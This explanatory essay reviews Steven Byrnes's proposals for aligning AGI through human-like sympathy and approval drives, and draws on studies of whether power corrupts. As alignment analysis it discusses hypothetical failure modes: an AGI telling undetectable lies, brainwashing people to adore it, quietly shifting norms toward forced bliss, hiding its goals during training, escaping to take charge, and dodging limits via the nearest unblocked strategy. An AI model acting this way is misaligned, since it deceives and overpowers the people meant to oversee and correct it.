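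Maximizing an AGI's sympathy wouldn't be safe either. One reader told Byrnes they felt almost no guilt or concern for others, despite being extremely sensitive to what people thought. Byrnes considered low arousal an unlikely explanation. One possibility he suggested was that other people's suffering had once been so painful to this reader that they unconsciously learned to shut it out. He compared this to litter in a park. People may pick up a single ugly piece, but if somebody has emptied a whole dumpster on the grass, they sit somewhere else. So an AGI might fail to help people because their pain bothers it too little or too much.

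### Leaving out spite

A low setting can't explain ordinary cruelty, in which the circuit works at full strength and the other person counts as an enemy. Byrnes would prevent this by keeping the friend/enemy parameter positive all the time. Zoe's pain could then only be unpleasant to the AGI, which would never get a reward for seeing people suffer or for picking a fight.

Byrnes thinks such an AGI would still stand up to bullies, since sympathy for the victims and some practical reasoning would give it enough reason to. That seems right, but an AGI that regards everyone as a friend has another weakness. *Social drives 1* notes that anyone who cares how other people feel can be manipulated by those who exaggerate or fake their feelings. Human beings can come to see the faker as an enemy, but this AGI would have to work out that it was being fooled and then act against its sympathy.

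Byrnes himself worries that an AGI that never felt spite might misread spiteful people, because the predictors that pick up other people's feelings learn from one's own. The damage could be limited, because the circuit itself only needs a signal of whether somebody feels good or bad. Still, he thinks programmers might have to include a very low level of spite, or switch it on for part of training and then remove it.

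The programmers might also avoid the problem by not copying the brain at this point. The AGI would watch many videos of people and form its own concepts of their emotions to predict what they do next. The programmers would then find those concepts and label them. Byrnes leans towards this approach but sees a dilemma in it. If the programmers keep correcting the labels with new examples, new technology will eventually create situations in which the examples no longer capture what the programmers meant. If they stop, the AGI's concepts will keep changing as it learns, and the old labels will gradually come to mean something else.

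A reader of the *Notes* objected more broadly that whatever leads a system to form friendships will probably lead it to form enmities too, and that systems will resist attempts to separate the two more strongly as they become more capable. The reader based this on a general picture of complex adaptive systems and gave no mechanism. Byrnes expects separate cell groups for friends and enemies, which would make it easier to have one without the other, but neither he nor the reader can settle the question until somebody finds those groups.

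A better reason for doubt comes from Byrnes's own account of why people punish liars, where he adds that somebody who does so to win approval may not feel much anger. An AGI with no spite could also punish a liar, despite finding the liar's pain unpleasant, if it cared more about the approval. Many people who take part in atrocities may similarly want their comrades' respect more than they hate the victims. Removing spite gets rid of the pleasure in cruelty, but an AGI with Approval Reward could still be cruel to please somebody, and its behavior would depend heavily on whom it admired.

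### Whose suffering counts

Sympathy can also do harm, because it gives people a motive to look away from a friend's pain. People who work with the traumatised burn out and quit, and people drop friends who are always miserable. Somebody who can't get away may instead come to see the sufferer as an enemy or as less than a person. Byrnes thinks both happen, and this makes dehumanisation partly a product of sympathy, since a person who felt nothing would not need it.

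Holding the friend/enemy parameter positive would block one of these ways of avoiding another's suffering, but the AGI could still turn its attention elsewhere, treat the sufferer as an object or convince itself that they were fine. In people, anxiety helps prevent this by drawing attention back to whatever is worrying them. Leaving anxiety out of an AGI might therefore make it easier for the AGI to look away, even though anxiety looks like an obvious drive to omit. Byrnes does propose making it rewarding for the AGI to pay attention to people, which should help.

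Byrnes also worries about where the AGI will draw its moral circle, the boundary around those whose feelings matter to it. If the circle is too small, the AGI may care about people as little as people care about bacteria. If it is too large, the AGI may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears instead of humans. His real-life example of too large a circle is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA.

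This boundary can change in humans. Because of the innate detectors, nearly everybody includes their family and excludes bacteria, but someone may start to include bees after reading a blog post. Byrnes speculates that until sometime around 1300 to 800 BC, realistic images seemed alive to adults in the Near East, which would explain why Mesopotamians dressed and fed their statues and took them to visit other idols. If cultural change can move the boundary that far in people, programmers can't assume that an AGI will keep the one they gave it.

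Byrnes is inclined to tune the AGI's detectors to people and not to animals. The AGI would then treat animals well to the extent that people wanted it to, and he thinks they mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice. The meat industry suggests that many people accept bad treatment of animals when good treatment would require one. A reader pointed out that the AGI's concern for humans could also fade with geographical or ideological distance, so that it looked after its own country and gave very little weight to foreigners.

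### Forced bliss

An AGI that cared about all the right beings and never avoided thinking about their suffering could still be a disaster. Sympathy Reward produces a consequentialist desire, meaning a desire about how the future turns out. In this case the desire is for more pleasure and less suffering, and it gives no weight to what people choose for themselves. A powerful AGI with this drive alone might strap everybody to tables and put them on heroin drips. It might also kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", hypothetical matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

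*Social drives 1* describes the same pull in humans. Sympathy gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, or to put the friend into a machine that simulates a wonderful life, whatever the friend says. Most people wouldn't do either. Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward, which makes people take pride in respecting others' wishes and following social norms. He therefore wants an AGI to have both drives, even though Approval Reward causes problems of its own, such as flattery.

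The two then have to be balanced. Byrnes argues that extremely strong Sympathy Reward leads to forced bliss and extremely weak Sympathy Reward does nothing, so some range in between should do some good without overriding everything else. He concedes that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows where the range is. The range might also be narrow, or shift as the AGI becomes more capable and drugging everybody becomes easier.

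One of Byrnes's own examples suggests that Approval Reward does not reliably keep sympathy in check, even in people. He lists lobotomies among the things that sympathy can push people to do to the unhappy. Approval Reward should have held the surgeons back, but much of their profession admired the operation, and its inventor, António Egas Moniz, shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1949.

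## Power and value drift: would good motives last?

The surgeons who performed lobotomies could be challenged by colleagues, courts and patients' families, and the operation eventually fell out of favour. An AGI far more capable than any person might answer to nobody. It would also keep learning as long as it ran, so its motives might change from the ones its programmers gave it. Both worries have precedents in human history, since rulers whom nobody can restrain often become cruel, and some idealists have very different values by middle age.

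### When nobody could catch it

Byrnes went back and forth on the problem of power for a long time. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (8 July 2026), he presents it as an argument between a pessimist on one shoulder and an optimist on the other.

The pessimist argues that Byrnes, who considers himself unusually scrupulous, often refrains from lying because he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. He pictures this only because discovery is at least faintly plausible. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody could conceivably discover, so nothing would hold it back. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation among people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame one another, but would fail in an AGI that had power over everyone. An AGI that wanted admiration might even brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that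 they could adore it more.

The optimist replies that pride works without an audience. People care how they would look to Jesus, or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. (The pessimist points out that some people write fan fiction in which the hero compliments them.)

*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* explains how good motives could last. Suppose that programmers secretly press a reward button whenever they notice a robot following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want people to notice it following rules, so it could still break them in private. Approval Reward, by contrast, responds to thoughts. Someone planning an undetectable lie may still imagine how a friend would see it, and that thought is unpleasant in itself. If an AGI had the same drive, its reward function would respond to its thoughts about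 lying even if no human could detect the lie.

This reply is good but has two gaps. The AGI might learn not to think of the friend at the crucial moment, much as people learn to look away from suffering. It might also stop caring what humans think. Byrnes's nine-year-old hardly cared about the four-year-old who idolised him, and a superintelligence might feel the same way about all of us. Byrnes would let the programmers choose whose approval the AGI wants, using software that recognises particular people on video. He accepts that an AGI could later undo this choice by modifying itself. He thinks it wouldn't want to if its motives came out right, but says he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

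The pessimist then argues that an imaginary audience isn't enough in the long run, because people's behavior deteriorates when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others. Byrnes's theory suggests that powerful people gather flatterers partly because approval feels good, and they can get more of it by promoting admirers and dismissing critics. Eventually everyone whose reactions they see, or imagine when they are alone, admires whatever they do.

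The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about thirty years and, in Byrnes's view, "stayed pretty sane and humble". The example is weak because Lee's power wasn't absolute, as Byrnes grants, and his government detained political opponents without trial. Even a perfect example would show only that power doesn't corrupt everyone. The optimist also argues that if people do need occasional contact with others who could catch them, that need may depend on a brain setting that programmers could change in an AGI.

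Byrnes's account of his own honesty is a better argument for optimism. He dreads being caught in a lie, even by someone who wouldn't much mind. Yet he happily disagrees with people in public when he knows they will think less of him, as long as he is confident that he's right. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and fears failing by this standard even in private. One reader objected that being right may carry a faint expectation that others will eventually agree, in which case the hope of approval is still there.

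Byrnes ends up believing that some virtuous motives can survive extreme imbalances of power, but "it's not automatic", and they need a particular kind of setup. His evidence is mostly his own introspection, and he has never held much power.

Another reader, drawing on a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, suggested making the AGI so averse to risk that it would prefer a small guaranteed payment to a gamble on seizing the world. Byrnes answered that such offers matter only while people control the AGI's resources. An AGI running on a hundred servers, each with its own income, has no special reason to care about another $500. The reader replied that under the proposal an AI's attitude to risk doesn't change as it gets richer, so the offer would keep its value. That doesn't answer Byrnes's main point, that a powerful enough AGI could take what it wants without any risk.

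### Does power corrupt people?

Experimenters can test a modest version of the pessimist's claim about humans by giving some people power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with Swiss business students and real money in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). In the first of two experiments, 162 leaders each made one anonymous decision about how to pay themselves and their followers. A selfish choice gave the leader 50 extra points and cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a greedier option, which was worth 150 points to them and cost the followers 180. The estimated chance of a selfish choice was 39 percent for leaders with one follower and no greedier option, and 78 percent for those with three followers and the greedier option.

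In the second experiment, 168 leaders made fifteen decisions each. Beforehand, everybody said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 percent endorsed the selfish option. The researchers then gave some leaders more followers and, later, the greedier option. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option in advance, 44 of the 94 with low power (47 percent) never took it in the later rounds, compared with 13 of the 67 with high power (19 percent). Leaders who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

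These effects are large, but power may not explain all of them. The greedier option tripled the reward for selfishness. Extra followers also spread the harm. A selfish leader took 20 points from each of three people instead of 60 from one, which may have felt less unfair. The optimist could also point out that some leaders kept to their principles even though nobody could identify them.

Other research suggests that the effect depends on the person. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, DeCelles and colleagues (*Does power corrupt or enable?*, 2012) found that when people felt powerful, those with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly and those with a strong one acted less selfishly. Moral identity is roughly how much being moral matters to a person's self-image, so it is closer than a general honesty score to the pride that Byrnes relies on. Lamprinakos and colleagues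 (2024) likewise found that power can increase or decrease cheating, depending on which thoughts it makes people more confident in.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 48 papers with 14,871 participants. Briefly feeling powerful had no significant overall effect on whether people acted to benefit others, although the effect varied with how visible their behaviour was. A review of more than 400 studies, described in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), found that power amplifies emotion and leaders' existing traits. According to *Cheating at the Top*, a dominant personality explains dishonesty more consistently than power does, and dominant people are more likely to end up in charge.

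If power mostly amplifies the drives already present, this is fairly good news for Byrnes, because programmers could choose the AGI's drives. He sees no use for the drive to feel feared, for example, and would leave it out. But power would also amplify mistakes, so a fault in the AGI's drives that testers hardly noticed could become very important once nobody could overrule the AGI.

The experiments transfer poorly to an AGI. The leaders in the longer experiment earned about $59 on average and then went back to being ordinary students. None of them had permanent power over other people. They also had ordinary human drives, including those Byrnes would remove, so the results could make an AGI look more or less dangerous than it would be.

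### When outcomes compete with virtues

Even an AGI that no longer needed to fear anyone would have to reconcile its own desires. Byrnes relies on the desire to act well, which comes from Approval Reward, to restrain the desire for outcomes, which comes from Sympathy Reward. His pessimist expects the desire for outcomes to win, through something like what AI safety researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy, in which an agent forbidden one route to its goal takes the closest route its programmers overlooked.

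Suppose the AGI wants to fill the universe with hedonium but also wants to respect social norms. It can shift the norms slightly each year, without breaking any, until people approve of hedonium. It might do this without consciously intending to.

The optimist asks why the AGI's virtuous side would be so short-sighted, since it would notice the pattern, dislike it and oppose it. The pessimist replies that human culture drifts with barely any forethought. The optimist answers that nobody is in charge of human culture, whereas a single dominant AGI could plan. The pessimist then accuses the optimist of inconsistency, because virtues were supposed to be safe on the grounds that they weren't about outcomes, yet the optimist now relies on them to prevent a distant outcome.

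The optimist answers that an AGI could care about the story of its life and take pride both in cooperating now and in helping to bring about a good future. The pessimist says that these two aims will still conflict and that nothing guarantees the AGI will give the future enough weight. The optimist concedes that the plan might not work. Byrnes concludes that the problem is solvable in principle but could easily happen in practice.

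The way people plan gives some reason to think good motives would last. Byrnes argues in *6 reasons* that people seldom pursue distant goals for the sake of the outcome alone. An eighteen-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor has never been a doctor, so no past reward from being one can explain the choice. Byrnes thinks the student already feels proud of the plan. If he is right, people rarely start plans that nobody they admire would respect, and an AGI with Approval Reward might show the same restraint.

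But this restraint depends on what people admire, which the AGI would be changing. After each small shift in the norms, it would want the approval of people with slightly different standards, and the next shift might look fine by those standards.

### Why a kind AGI might change more than a ruthless one

An AGI's values could also change because it learned things that were not in its upbringing, even without any pressure from a desire for outcomes. AI safety researchers usually expect capable agents to protect their goals. An agent that wants to cure cancer also wants to keep wanting this until it finds a cure, since otherwise the cure might never come.

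People, by contrast, usually think it normal, and often good, for someone's values to change over the years, though they judge some changes more kindly than others. Byrnes jokes: "I was enculturated, you got indoctrinated, he got brainwashed."

Byrnes argues that people mostly endorse whichever desires their friends and idols would admire, which doesn't particularly favour the desires they have today. If their friends admire open-mindedness, they will be glad to let their desires change.

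A ruthless AGI might keep its goal forever, while one with human-like pride might change a great deal when it reflected on itself. Byrnes expects such changes to be as large as in people, or perhaps larger, because an AGI would have more ways to modify itself.

Combining the two social drives could make this worse. An AGI that wants less suffering has a reason to preserve that desire, since losing it would mean more suffering. Pride in being honest gives it less reason to preserve that pride. Over a long enough time, the desire for an outcome might outlast the virtues that restrained it. An AGI could also take pride in keeping its values constant, but only for as long as the people it admired cared about constancy.

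### Two dilemmas

Programmers might try to prevent drift by training the AGI continually or by fixing its values early. The *Notes* describe two dilemmas in which both options look unacceptable.

Programmers would face the "visceral reaction updating dilemma" when labelling the AGI's concepts of emotions, and the same problem applies to honesty. For example, people might label the AGI's statements as honest or dishonest, and these labels would train its gut reactions, which would then influence what it wants.

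- If the labelling continues, the AGI may one day invent a way of arranging true facts that leaves people believing something false. The people doing the labelling are fooled too and mark this as honest, so the AGI learns to feel good about it.
- If the labelling stops, the AGI's reactions stay attached to the concepts it had at the time. Years later it may communicate with other AIs by exchanging memories instead of sentences, and its old dislike of lying may not extend to a doctored memory.

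The pessimist doubts that programmers could remove the need for real human contact, because contact keeps correcting people's gut reactions. Without it, those reactions could slowly lose their meaning.

The "value drift dilemma" is about whether to make any values permanent. Byrnes's example is the belief that torture is bad.

- If the programmers leave even this open to change, they can't predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding.
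- If they lock it in, they prevent moral growth and build something brittle. Programmers in 1700 who locked in the opinions of their day might have made slavery permanent. Even a ban on torture would need interpreting if somebody made a digital copy of a person and replayed a painful memory to it.

For a while, Byrnes kept rejecting each approach because of one half of a dilemma, then rejecting its replacement because of the other half. He decided that this was a mistake, since humanity would face both dilemmas even if AGI were impossible. If he has to choose, he would mostly keep updating the AGI's reactions and leave its values open, as happens with people now. He would trust the AGI to use its foresight to preserve the values important to it.

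That trust is hard to reconcile with his claim that Approval Reward creates no particular force for preserving values. The AGI could foresee how its values would change and still have no reason to prevent it. The comparison with humanity is also too reassuring, because human values change across billions of people who argue with one another, while an AGI that thought a thousand times faster than a person might go through centuries of moral change before anybody noticed.

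One reader proposed an AGI that predicts where a series of changes to itself would lead, and refuses to begin if the result would be something like torture. The reader recognised that the AGI mustn't defend every accidental feature of its original mind in the same way. It would need decent values to start with and some willingness to defer to people.

### An AGI that loves the truth

Byrnes's tentative answer is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It could read every book and website but not alter them. It would work out what humanity should do about superintelligence and tell people what it found. Because it would talk instead of building things, it could think about dangerous technologies before they changed the world. This would postpone only some of the drift, since Byrnes thinks hard philosophical thinking alone could transform how an AGI understands the world.

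The AGI has to be disagreeable because most people don't think it's kind or helpful to keep pressing someone who is wrong, so an AGI that modelled itself on ordinary helpfulness would tend to flatter people.

Byrnes explains how an AI could come to value honesty by describing two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" way, people Bob admires love wine, so he takes it up to impress them. In the "desire-first" way, Bob starts by loving the taste. His excitement about wine makes him admire other enthusiasts, and Approval Reward then makes him proud to be the kind of person they would admire.

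Byrnes distrusts the person-first way for an AGI. Suppose the AGI wants the approval of someone called Hugh. Some of the things Hugh approves of may be dishonest, but all of them end with his approval. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because it immediately affects how Hugh reacts. The AGI is therefore likely to become willing to lie to please him.

In the desire-first approach, programmers would give the AGI an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. This alone wouldn't make it safe, since any capable agent wants to avoid confusion. But the AGI would get excited when it saw people work something out and explain it clearly, and this would lead it to admire them. It would then take pride in its own honesty and clarity. Byrnes thinks this pride could survive extreme power.

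He also suspects that people's excitement about an idea affects their sense of how others feel about it, which makes sharing it rewarding. He used to attribute this to a mistaken belief that other people have the same interests, which a clever AGI would soon correct. He now leans towards some kind of cross-talk between thoughts, which wouldn't require a false belief, but he hasn't worked out the details.

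Byrnes admits that nobody who understood algorithms but knew nothing about humans would design such a convoluted system. He got the idea partly from his own temperament and says he probably likes it because it feels familiar. One reader wondered how the AGI would decide which truths to look for, and suspected that human truth-seekers choose by unconsciously calculating status. Byrnes replied that the AGI should have some long-term goals, but not only long-term goals. He also thinks status is too abstract to be an innate goal, and notes that people sometimes stand up for principles when they expect everyone to scorn them.

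The plan could fail in other ways. If the AGI cared too much about the future, it would try to escape and take charge. If it cared too little, it wouldn't work on what mattered. Byrnes believes a middle ground exists because some people seem to occupy it. People might also ignore good advice, especially if it called for drastic action, and a superhumanly persuasive AGI could convince them to follow bad advice. A love of truth doesn't make anyone kind, so the AGI would still need sympathy for the right beings. Byrnes says of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he likes the alternatives even less, including an obedient assistant and an AGI that deals with dangerous rivals on its own.

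### Do safe motives have to be human?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that an AI's motives must resemble ours this closely. He is responding to the argument in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that machine learning will produce AIs with strange, alien motives and that disaster will follow. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he argues that an AI's virtues or rules can be quite unlike a human's without leading to disaster, as long as it behaves safely whenever it actually gets a dangerous opportunity to go rogue.

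Byrnes says it would be surprising if the best plan for AGI turned out to be the one that copies biology, and he hopes to find a more general framework in which the human case is one example. Carlsmith's standard is easier to meet than a demand for perfect values, at least for an AI with few opportunities to do harm. A superintelligence would have such opportunities constantly, and many would be unlike anything in its tests, so programmers would still need to know how its motives would carry over to new situations.

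Carlsmith accepts that his argument leaves some familiar worries in place. An AI might behave well in training just to hide what it wants. If its scruples ruled out one plan, an AI with long-term goals might also find the most similar plan they allowed (the "nearest unblocked strategy"). It could look for such workarounds whether its scruples were human or alien.
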